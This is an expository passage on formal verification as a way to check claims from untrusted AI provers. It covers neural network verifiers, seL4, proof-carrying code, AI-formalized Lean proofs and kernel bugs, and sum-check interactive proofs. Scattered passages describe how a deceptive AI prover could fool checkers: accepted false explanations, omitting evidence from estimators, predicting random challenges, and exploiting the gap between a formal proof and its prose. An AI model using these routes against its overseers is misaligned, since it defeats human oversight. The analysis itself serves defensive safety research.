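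Showing that a network is unsafe is therefore an NP claim, with the bad input as evidence, and showing that it is safe is a coNP claim. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), by Isac, Barrett and colleagues, spells out the consequence: if every safe case had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP. (This result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.)

In practice, verifiers rely on each ReLU neuron being either on or off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90, but the verifier can usually rule out large groups of them together. It calculates bounds on each neuron's input, finds that many neurons are always on or always off in the region of interest, and splits into cases only when it has to.

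### What current verifiers can handle

The annual competition for these tools is a good guide to the state of the art. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks in the 2026 edition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, establishing safety in 1,982 cases and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

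The largest network was an image classifier from an older generation. It came with only 18 questions, and in some of them only a single pixel could vary. The vision transformers were much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers had shrunk them because transformers are hard to verify.

Training a network to be easier to verify helps only partly. In benchmarks built from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. Such training can also lower accuracy. Two of the classifiers, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel, labelled fewer than 58% of unaltered images correctly.

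The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The worst gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users of a verifier written by an AI have good reason to want proofs they can check separately. The competition does not yet require such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

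### The size of verification proofs

A verifier can produce a proof by recording its case splits as a tree. At each leaf (the end of a branch), the linear equations and limits contradict each other, and a list of multipliers proves this. For example, suppose a + b = 3, a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1. Multiplying both limits by 1 and adding them gives a + b ≤ 2, which contradicts the equation. The prover has to find the multipliers, while the checker only multiplies and adds.

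*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The proofs for 113 safe cases had about 1.46 million leaves, or an average of 13,000 per case. The check failed on 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors, and a more exact solver confirmed each one in under 20 seconds.

Verifiers also record intermediate results, many of which turn out to be unnecessary. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that proofs for ACAS Xu contained an average of 302,000 lists of multipliers, counting these results. Removing the unnecessary ones left about 53,000 and cut the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8. For a set of larger image classifiers, checking a proof originally took 1,633 seconds on average, longer than the 1,278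 seconds it took to answer the question. Removing the unnecessary lists cut the checking time to 266 seconds. The untrusted side can do this preparation, as with Heule's proof about colourings.

Another way to shorten the proof is to leave out the multipliers. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer record only which neurons are on or off at each leaf. On networks with 27,000 to 1.7 million parameters, their proofs averaged 95 or 230 leaves, depending on the verifier, although the longest had over 10,000. Their checker has about 800 lines of code and confirmed 363 of 400 cases, against 70 for the earlier system. But the shorter proofs leave the checker to establish that each leaf is contradictory. It does this by calling Gurobi, a large commercial optimisation program, which makes the trusted base much bigger.

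*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the claim for a smaller network that approximates the original, and also proving that the approximation is sound. Interpretability researchers are also starting to use verifiers. The algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) search a vision model for a small circuit that provably agrees with the full model throughout a region of inputs. If such circuits existed for large models, they could provide the kind of explanation that compact proofs need.

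### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that funded their project, has been developing this idea for several years. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, starts from the principle that two quantities count as independent until someone gives an argument that they are related.

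Suppose gas escapes from a laboratory only if two valves fail together, and each fails once in 1,000 runs. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of one escape in a million runs. A proof can guarantee only that gas escapes in at most one run in 1,000, because the valves might always fail together. Similarly, for 100 errors of size 1 with no known pattern, the estimate for their sum is around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. Estimates could therefore stay informative in deep networks, where worst-case limits become useless.

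ARC wants a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a reasonable estimate. Christiano and colleagues left open how to build one. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores one condition, that the estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

This approach works only if surprising facts about networks have explanations that the estimator can use. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in 2023 that whatever seems to be an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Eric Neyman restates this for circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), proposing that if a circuit behaves surprisingly, some short argument explains why.

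ARC has turned this into a precise conjecture, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs, with 3n bits in and 3n bits out. A circuit has the special property if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about 1 in 2^n of producing such an output, so about 2^n of them should do so. For n = 20, that is about a million exceptions, and having none would be an extraordinary coincidence. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time checker with two features:

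- For every circuit that has the property, some explanation of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) suggests replacing random circuits with wide neural networks that have random weights, which would bring the conjecture closer to the systems ARC cares about.

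The conjecture is weaker than the claim that every circuit with the property has a short proof of it. If NP equals coNP, such proofs exist, because the property is a coNP claim, and the conjecture follows. But the conjecture could also be true if NP and coNP differ, because the checker is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property.

That allowance is a problem when the prover is untrusted. The 99% refers to random circuits. An AI that wants to deceive the checker could instead search for a circuit that lacks the property but comes with an explanation the checker accepts, and the conjecture does not rule this out.

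The prover can also mislead an estimator by leaving something out. If a single controller operates both valves, they may well fail together, and the true risk could be close to one in 1,000. A prover that knows about the controller can leave it out, so that the estimate stays at one in a million. This would not work with a proof, because new information cannot make a valid proof invalid. A checker that accepts estimates therefore needs someone else to look for arguments the prover left out.

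## Verified software and machine-written mathematics: measured costs

Unlike a trained network, ordinary software has programmers who had a reason for each line, and a prover can turn those reasons into a formal proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and what other programs may do). The Australian research group Trustworthy Systems proved by hand that seL4's code does what its specification requires.

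### Twenty-seven lines of proof per line of code

seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is 200,000 lines long, so each verified line of code needed about 27 lines of proof. On paper it would make a stack half a metre high. Design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years altogether, including new research and new tools. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, a summary of the team's 2009 paper, puts the proof work specific to seL4 at about 11 person-years, or 18,000 lines per person per year. A computer can re-check the result in hours.

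These 200,000 lines are instructions to Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them). Isabelle may expand one line into many small logical steps.

The proof shows that seL4 never crashes and always follows its specification, provided that the compiler (which translates C into machine code), the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine all work correctly (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010, *seL4*). *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the machine code matches the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted, though the hardware still does. Gernot Heiser, a member of the group, explains on the blog microkerneldude that this later proof also rules out the risk that the compiler's developers and seL4's developers interpret the rules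 of C differently.

The later work also proves that seL4 enforces access control. This proof tests the specification as well as the code, because it would fail if a gap in the specification let one program read another's memory without permission. Such tests only find the kinds of gap that somebody thought to look for.

### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, lets a computer check programs from untrusted sources, whereas the seL4 team verified its own program. This makes proof-carrying code the closest precedent for demanding proofs from an untrusted AI. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the sender attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The receiver's computer then goes through the program one instruction at a time, works out a formula that must be true for the program to be safe, and checks that the attached proof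 proves this formula.

For example, suppose a small program filters network packets, each at least 64 bytes long, and the policy forbids reading past the end of a packet. The bytes are numbered from 0. For the instruction "read byte 40", the formula is "40 < length", which follows from "length ≥ 64" in one step. For "read byte x", where x comes from the packet itself, there is no proof, because x could be anything. The sender has to add an instruction that stops the program if x is too large. The formula then becomes "if x < length, then x < length", which is trivial.

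If someone alters the program on its way to the receiver, the receiver's computer works out the formula for the altered version, and the old proof either fails or still shows that this version is safe.

Necula and Lee's packet filters took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check. The receiver checks each filter once, after which the filter runs at full speed with no further safety checks. In 2001 Necula and S. P. Rahul measured the size of type-safety proofs for programs compiled from Java. Type safety roughly means that a program never misuses memory. They replaced the written proof with a string of hints that the checker uses to choose which rule to try. The hints averaged 12% of the size of the program. They were 30 times smaller than proofs in the earlier format, so those proofs must have been about 3.6 times as large as the program.

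These figures are in bytes and seL4's are in lines, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for the units alone to explain. Type safety is a much weaker claim than "this program does everything its specification requires". The compiler could also write the type-safety proofs automatically, since it already had the information that made its output safe. Designers who can settle for a simple policy can therefore expect much shorter proofs, but those proofs guarantee less, since a packet filter that never misuses memory can still let the wrong packets through.

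### Finding proofs gets cheaper

Necula and Lee regarded producing the proofs as the main practical difficulty of their method, and for decades this was true of formal proof in general. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives the cost of a famous example, the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. Turning its proof into a form that a computer can check took about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems began to do this kind of translation largely by themselves:

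| Proof | Written by | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | About 11 person-years | 200,000 |
| Kepler conjecture | People | About 20 work-years | 500,000 |
| Much of a topology textbook (January 2026) | AI | 2 weeks | 130,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | AI | 11 days | 13.4 million |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and relied on a large body of earlier work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its AI model Claude worked largely autonomously and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems while formalizing a proof of the theorem in Lean.

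The times in the table are much better documented than the costs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had £1 million for a five-year project to formalize part of the same theorem, and in Xena's *FLT* (2026) he wonders whether Anthropic spent more than that in its 11 days. OpenAI estimated the cost of a different set of results, the 722 mathematics manuscripts it released in October 2026, as the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result, according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. That is far less than a mathematician's salary, but it's unclear whether the estimate includes the cost of writing Lean code, which came with only about 45% of the papers.

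A proof can now be formalized within about a day of its discovery. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was formalized in Lean the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on 26 October and described manuscripts of such proofs as "a form of raw research data".

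None of this makes the proofs shorter and, if anything, AI-written proofs are longer than they need to be. The company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the proof of the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. If printed like the seL4 proof, the Fermat proof would make a stack about 33 metres high. An AI has little reason to look for a shorter argument when a long one is easy to produce and the checker will accept it, so a designer who wants short proofs probably has to limit their length.

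At seL4's ratio of 27 lines of proof per line of code, a program with a million lines would need 27 million lines of proof. Writing them would take about 1,500 person-years at the seL4 team's pace, or 22 days at the Fermat project's pace of about 1.2 million lines a day. The comparison is crude, since proofs about operating systems and proofs about number theory are different work. In either case, the checker would have to check all 27 million lines.

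### Programs that come with proofs

Researchers have also measured how well AI writes verified software. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for having a language model write a program from a formal specification together with a proof that the program meets it. (The contrast is with "vibe coding", where the model works from an ordinary description and may leave bugs.) They tested off-the-shelf models on 12,504 specifications in three languages:

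| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |

Part of the difference arises because Dafny passes most of the small steps to an automatic solver, whereas Lean needs a complete proof that its own checker can verify. Dafny is therefore easier for the model, but its users normally have to trust the solver as well. On an older kind of task that used only Dafny, the success rate of language models rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

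These numbers date from September 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. By early 2026, a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved the new code correct. According to De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, nobody expected this to be possible yet.

A success in the benchmark means that the verifier accepted the program, which shows only that the program meets its specification. For example, a program that copies every file unchanged meets an obvious specification for a compression program, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Vericoding* tasks start from existing specifications, some of which a machine translated from ordinary documentation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that the specifications in these tasks are not always complete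 or consistent.

### Checking 13 million lines

Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own computer, which quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, although the proof has only about five times as many lines.

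Compiling is more work than checking because it includes running the instructions that build each proof. A prover can do that part and hand over the finished proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a new checker can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using eight threads. At that rate per line, the Fermat proof would take nine minutes. If its lines take longer to check than Mathlib's by the same factor as they took longer to compile, it would take about half an hour. Both times are only estimates so far, since de Moura, who created Lean, also writes that the current method for running separate checkers does not scale to proofs of this size. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

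Even so, checking the Fermat proof takes far less time than finding it did, which was not true of Heule's petabyte-scale search record. The Fermat proof contains an argument and omits the failed attempts made along the way.

Buzzard's experience also shows how a checker can end up depending on the prover. He compiled the proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because Lean code can run other code during compilation and could in theory delete his files. The machine that could handle the proof belonged to the company whose AI had written it. This dependence was fine for Fermat's Last Theorem, which almost every number theorist already believed. A checker that suspects the prover should ask for the finished proof as plain data and read it on its own machine, which takes more computing resources as proofs get longer.

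### Bugs in the checker

Lean checks every proof with a small core program called the kernel. If the kernel is correct, a false theorem cannot pass, even if the rest of Lean or anything an AI writes is faulty or malicious. To guard against mistakes in the kernel, users can run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that got past both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, because that part disappeared during an intermediate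 step. Anyone who put nonsense there could prove any statement, including false ones. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that let this particular nonsense through.

The nanoda bug had been public for about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report. Lean's developers fixed their own bug within an hour of receiving a reduced version of the exploit. Because the false proof needed two separate bugs, de Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if users keep them up to date. Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, is more sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and he considers stored proofs a heavy burden on memory for so little benefit. Better evidence for independent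 checkers came within days, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught all of them.

Other parts of the system can mislead people even when the kernel's logic is sound. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in how Lean extracted substrings at extremely large positions. Ilunga used it to make Lean display a tick beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long.

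Lean's developers responded by verifying the checker itself. Claude, supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote a new checker called con-leche and proved that whatever it accepts is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof. The proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that any such proof needs an assumption of this kind. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still contain a bug, so Breitner also had AI translate the checker into a second programming language and verified the translation. A compiler bug would then go unnoticed only if it occurred in the compilers for both languages.

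When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, con-leche was one of the tools people used to check it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers for Lean and writes that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This is reassuring about current models doing mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about an AI trying to get a dangerous action approved, because such an AI would have much more to gain from a bug.

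### Proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect checker still confirms only the formal statement it receives. Buzzard gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The following looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the statement and someone would eventually notice why.

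A mistake is harder to notice when the formal statement is true but differs from what readers think it is. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, but a reader who sees that the code compiles could easily think Lean has confirmed the conjecture. Buzzard found that of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

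Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a related complaint in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* about OpenAI's September proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This casts no doubt on the theorem, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough to establish it, but it does mean that the Lean check gives readers little reason to trust the written argument. An AI that submits a formal proof with a plain-language explanation could exploit the same gap, since the checker examines only the proof.

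Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate every text faithfully into Lean. A safety team has an easier task because it needs to translate only one specification and can reword it until it is unambiguous.

Reading the formal statement can be a lot of work. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but the AI company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, describes a new public registry that helps with part of this problem. Authors submit a short file that states the theorem, separately from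 the proof, which can be any length. A program checks that the proof proves exactly that statement, and then a language model judges whether the statement matches the authors' plain-language description. Tao stresses that this falls well short of human review. For a safety proof from an untrusted AI, it would also mean relying on another AI for the most important step, checking that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean.

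Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem from them. Mathematicians already believed the classification, and a wrong definition would probably have made it false. A safety proof doesn't provide the same evidence about its definitions. If a specification leaves one poisonous gas off its list of harmful substances, "no harmful substance escapes" becomes easier to prove.

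## Counting solutions: an interactive proof where a written one is too long

A checker needs years to read a petabyte-long proof from beginning to end. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover random questions instead of reading a written proof, and a prover making a false claim almost always contradicts itself.

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) repeats a textbook example. A colour-blind checker holds two wallets, and the prover says one is red and the other green. The checker puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks the prover which is which. A prover who sees a difference always gets this right. If the wallets are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

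In an interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim (completeness), and no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a false one except with a small probability (soundness).

The safety claim "no circumstances lead to harm" means that a certain formula, one that is true exactly when the circumstances lead to harm, has zero solutions. A checker that can verify the number of solutions can therefore verify that the action is safe in the world model.

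### From logic to polynomials

The first step is to write 1 for true and 0 for false and turn the formula into arithmetic. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, use these rules:

| Logic | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − A |
| A and B | A × B |
| A or B | A + B − A × B |

The formula "x1 or x2" becomes g = x1 + x2 − x1x2. The values of g for the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, the number of solutions.

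Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has a value at points such as x1 = 7 and x2 = 5. These extra points are useful because two formulas with 100 variables may differ in only one of their 2^100 combinations, which a checker trying random combinations would almost never find. Two different polynomials whose powers are low compared with the range of numbers in use differ at nearly every point, so one random point is usually enough to tell them apart.

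To keep the numbers small, both parties calculate modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. The example below uses 101, so −23 and 78 count as the same number.

### The sum-check protocol

The prover claims that the four values of g add up to 3. The checker could easily add them up itself, but the same steps also work with 100 variables:

1. The prover replaces x1 with an unknown X and adds up g for the two values of x2. Since g(X, 0) = X and g(X, 1) = 1, it sends X + 1.
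2. The checker adds the values of X + 1 at 0 and 1. They are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 as claimed.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and calculates 7 + 1 = 8. The prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 8.
4. The prover replaces x2 with an unknown Y and sends g(7, Y) = 7 − 6Y.
5. The checker adds the values of 7 − 6Y at 0 and 1. They are 7 and 1, which add up to 8.
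6. The checker picks another random number, say 5, and calculates 7 − 30 = −23. It then works out g(7, 5) from the formula and gets 7 + 5 − 35 = −23. The two agree, so it accepts.

Each round removes one variable from the sum, so a formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds. The checker evaluates the formula only once, at the end. If each variable appears at most ten times in the formula, no variable is raised to a power above 10, so each message from the prover contains at most 11 numbers. The prover therefore sends at most 1,100 numbers, whereas a proof by cases has 2^100 lines.

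### Why a false claim fails

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It cannot send X + 1, because the values of X + 1 at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It might instead send 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3. The two lines meet only at X = 0, so if the checker picks 0, the prover's next claim is true and it can answer honestly from then on.

If the checker picks 7, the prover has to defend the value 15 when the true value is 8. The prover might send 7 + Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. This line meets the true one, 7 − 6Y, only at Y = 0. If the checker then picks 5 for Y, it gets 12 from the prover's line and −23 from the formula, and rejects the claim.

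The prover therefore has at most one lucky number out of 101 in each of two rounds, so a false claim survives with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2%. In general, two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power) agree at no more than d points. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, give the resulting bound for m variables with degree at most d in each:

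soundness error ≤ m × d / |F|,

where |F| is the number of possible remainders, here 101. The checker also has to reject any message whose degree is too high, since a polynomial of high degree could agree with the true one at almost every point.

The prime must be larger than the largest possible count, because 0 and 101 solutions look the same modulo 101. For 100 variables of degree 10, a prime just above 2^100, which has only 31 digits, is large enough and makes the error less than 10^−27.

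The prover must send each message before it learns the checker's next random number. If it knew that the checker would pick 7, it could claim a sum of 4 and send 87 + 32X. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 206, which is 4 modulo 101. Its value at 7 is 311, which is 8 modulo 101, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly and the checker would accept the false claim.

A record of the conversation therefore convinces only someone who knows that the prover could not predict the random numbers. This means an operating system cannot store the record for anyone to check again, as it can with a written proof. The trusted base must also include the source of random numbers. The mathematics of the protocol adds little risk, since *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves its security properties in Isabelle.

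### IP = PSPACE

Researchers once believed that the hardest coNP claims had no interactive proofs. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) showed that all coNP claims have them. Its protocol verifies the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Every problem of counting solutions can be translated into calculating a permanent. László Babai and Lance Fortnow, and also Adi Shamir, then found versions that verify the number of solutions of a formula directly.

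Shamir went further and proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a polynomial-time checker can verify a "yes" by interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes coNP and questions about games, such as whether a player can force a win within a polynomial number of moves. Interactive proofs can therefore verify safety claims in which an adversary answers each move.

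These claims alternate between "for every" and "there is". "For every x" becomes the polynomial's value at x = 0 multiplied by its value at x = 1, which can double the degree in the other variables. A hundred such steps could raise the degree to 2^100. Shamir kept the degree low by adding variables. Alexander Shen later used a simpler method, which replaces every power of x with x. This doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

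Interactive proofs avoid the limit that applies to written proofs if NP and coNP differ, because the checker accepts a tiny risk of error and asks questions that the prover cannot foresee. Their soundness holds even against a prover of unlimited power, without any unproven assumption about what is hard to compute, as a designer would want when the prover is a much stronger AI.

### The cost to an honest prover

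The checker does little work because the prover does so much. With 100 variables, the prover must add up g over 2^99 combinations to compute its first message, which no computer could finish. Couillard and colleagues note that the prover's exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case unless P equals PSPACE. If the honest prover were always fast, anyone could run the prover and the checker on one computer and quickly solve every problem in PSPACE.

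The method is most useful when the prover can go through all the cases and the checker cannot. Suppose whether an explosion happens depends on all 40 pipe joints in a laboratory, and the formula relating them is short but can't be split into parts. A checker takes 18 minutes to read a proof by cases. If the formula has degree 10, the checker reads only 440 numbers with sum-check, while the prover evaluates the formula about 12 trillion times, which a cluster of computers can do. Each additional joint doubles the prover's work. If one evaluation takes 1,000 operations, a prover with as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 could handle about 64 joints.

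Ordinary solvers often avoid going through every case. Couillard and colleagues argue that interactive proofs have not been used in practice because the provers list every combination, even when a solver would finish quickly. They built a prover that uses binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test one variable at a time and merge repeated parts. A solver that uses these diagrams already calculates nearly everything the prover needs, so producing the proof multiplies its work by only a constant factor.

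The protocol also turns the claim about the count into a claim about the polynomial's value at one point. If no variable has a power above 1, setting every variable to 1/2 gives the fraction of combinations that are solutions. In the example above, g(1/2, 1/2) = 3/4 because three of the four combinations are solutions.

Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, extended this to model checking, which tests whether a formal description of a system has a certain property. One such property is "from every state the system can reach, it can return to a safe state". They tested their program on 53 standard benchmarks that it could finish within 15 minutes:

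| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 5.84 times as long on average as NuSMV, an established tool that supplies no proof |
| Solving and proving | Twice as long on average as solving alone |
| Checking | Never more than 3.6 seconds |
| Soundness error | At most 2.54 in ten million |

This is good evidence that interactive proofs can work for formal safety properties. However, the checker has to process a list of the solver's steps, which is exponentially long in the worst case. On some benchmarks, checking took almost as long as proving.

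Czerner and colleagues also describe a version that works through the steps in the opposite order and saves memory. It is sound only if the prover forgets each question after answering it. They consider this assumption reasonable for a prover that may have bugs but isn't malicious. A designer worried about a deceptive AI should use the original order, even though it takes more memory.

### Checking an ordinary computation

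In work first published in 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues asked which claims can be proved with both an efficient prover and an efficient checker. Their protocol verifies claims of the form "this program gives this output on this input". In earlier protocols, the prover needed more than polynomial time for even easy claims of this kind, because those protocols turned the whole computation into one large algebraic expression.

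The new protocol arranges the computation in layers of additions and multiplications, in which each operation uses two values from the layer before. It works backwards from the output:

1. The prover states the output.
2. The parties treat the values in each layer as points on a polynomial. Any value of the output layer's polynomial is a sum over pairs of values from the layer before, so the sum-check protocol reduces the claim about the output to a claim about that earlier layer at two random points.
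3. A short exchange combines the two points into one.
4. The parties repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, which the checker already has.

For a computation with S operations in d layers and an input of length n, the prover's time is polynomial in S, and the checker's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S. For a trillion operations, log S is only about 40, so checking takes much less time than running the computation if there are few layers. If each operation needs the result of the one before, d is close to S and the checker saves no time.

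The computation also needs a regular structure that the checker can describe briefly. Otherwise, the checker must first do preparatory work that takes as long as the computation, and it can use the result of that work only once.

The 2008 theorem bounds the prover's time only by a polynomial in S, which could be far more than S. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) puts the overhead of this protocol and of a 2013 version by Justin Thaler at a logarithmic or constant factor. With that overhead, a prover that can run the computation can usually also prove the result.

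This protocol could help with the compact proofs that Gross and colleagues developed for neural networks, which require a checker to repeat a long calculation on the network's weights. An untrusted prover could run the calculation instead, and the checker could verify the output with work roughly proportional to the number of weights, provided the calculation has few layers. Among other safety claims, the protocol can confirm that a simulation of one reaction kept the pressure below a limit. It can confirm the same for all circumstances only if the prover has enough computing power to run a computation that covers them all.

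### Two proposals for checking AI successors

Carlson proposes interactive proofs as a general method for proving that advanced AI is safe. Humans would use them to check the first generation, which would then check the second, and so on. Each generation would be weaker than the one it checks, and interactive proofs are meant for checkers that are weaker than the prover.

Carlson's main example gives each axiom and rule of an AI's control system its own prime number. A behaviour's number is the product of the primes on the path that leads to it. For a simple robot, the path to the question "Is task ethical?" gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558, where 31 stands for the question. A behaviour counts as forbidden if none of the system's primes divides its number.

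This encoding leaves out most of what matters for safety. Because 558 is divisible by 31, the checker knows that the robot reached the ethical question, but not whether it answered correctly. Multiplication also loses the order of the steps, as Carlson acknowledges, so "ask, then act" has the same number as "act, then ask". The order matters for safety, though Carlson considers it irrelevant to the number test. The checker doesn't need a stronger prover for this test, since any computer can divide by 31.

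Carlson also suggests testing randomly chosen behaviours. If one behaviour in a billion is dangerous, 1,000 random tests have about a one in a million chance of finding it. Sum-check avoids this problem because a single bad case changes the polynomial at nearly every point. Carlson's tests lack this property, and the small error probabilities in the paper apply only to the behaviours that the checker tests.

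Another of Carlson's examples does use polynomials this way. It compares an AI's control program with a trusted copy by evaluating both as polynomials at random points. This can detect changes in programs of a restricted type, but the checker should calculate both values itself. In Carlson's version the prover calculates them, so a dishonest prover could report the same number twice. Even a correct comparison shows only that the program matches the trusted copy, which may be unsafe.

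Carlson admits that the field has no precise definition of "safe" and calls the methods necessary but not sufficient. The paper's requirements include a property to prove and a representation that an interactive proof can use. Nobody has supplied either for the safety of a general AI.

In a second proposal, an agent with a formal definition of a good action would build a more powerful successor. The successor would suggest actions and use an interactive proof to convince the agent that each one is good.

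This avoids part of the Löbian obstacle, because the agent only has to accept the soundness theorem for sum-check, which is ordinary mathematics about polynomials and applies to every prover. The agent doesn't have to trust its successor's axioms or prove that everything the successor proves is true.

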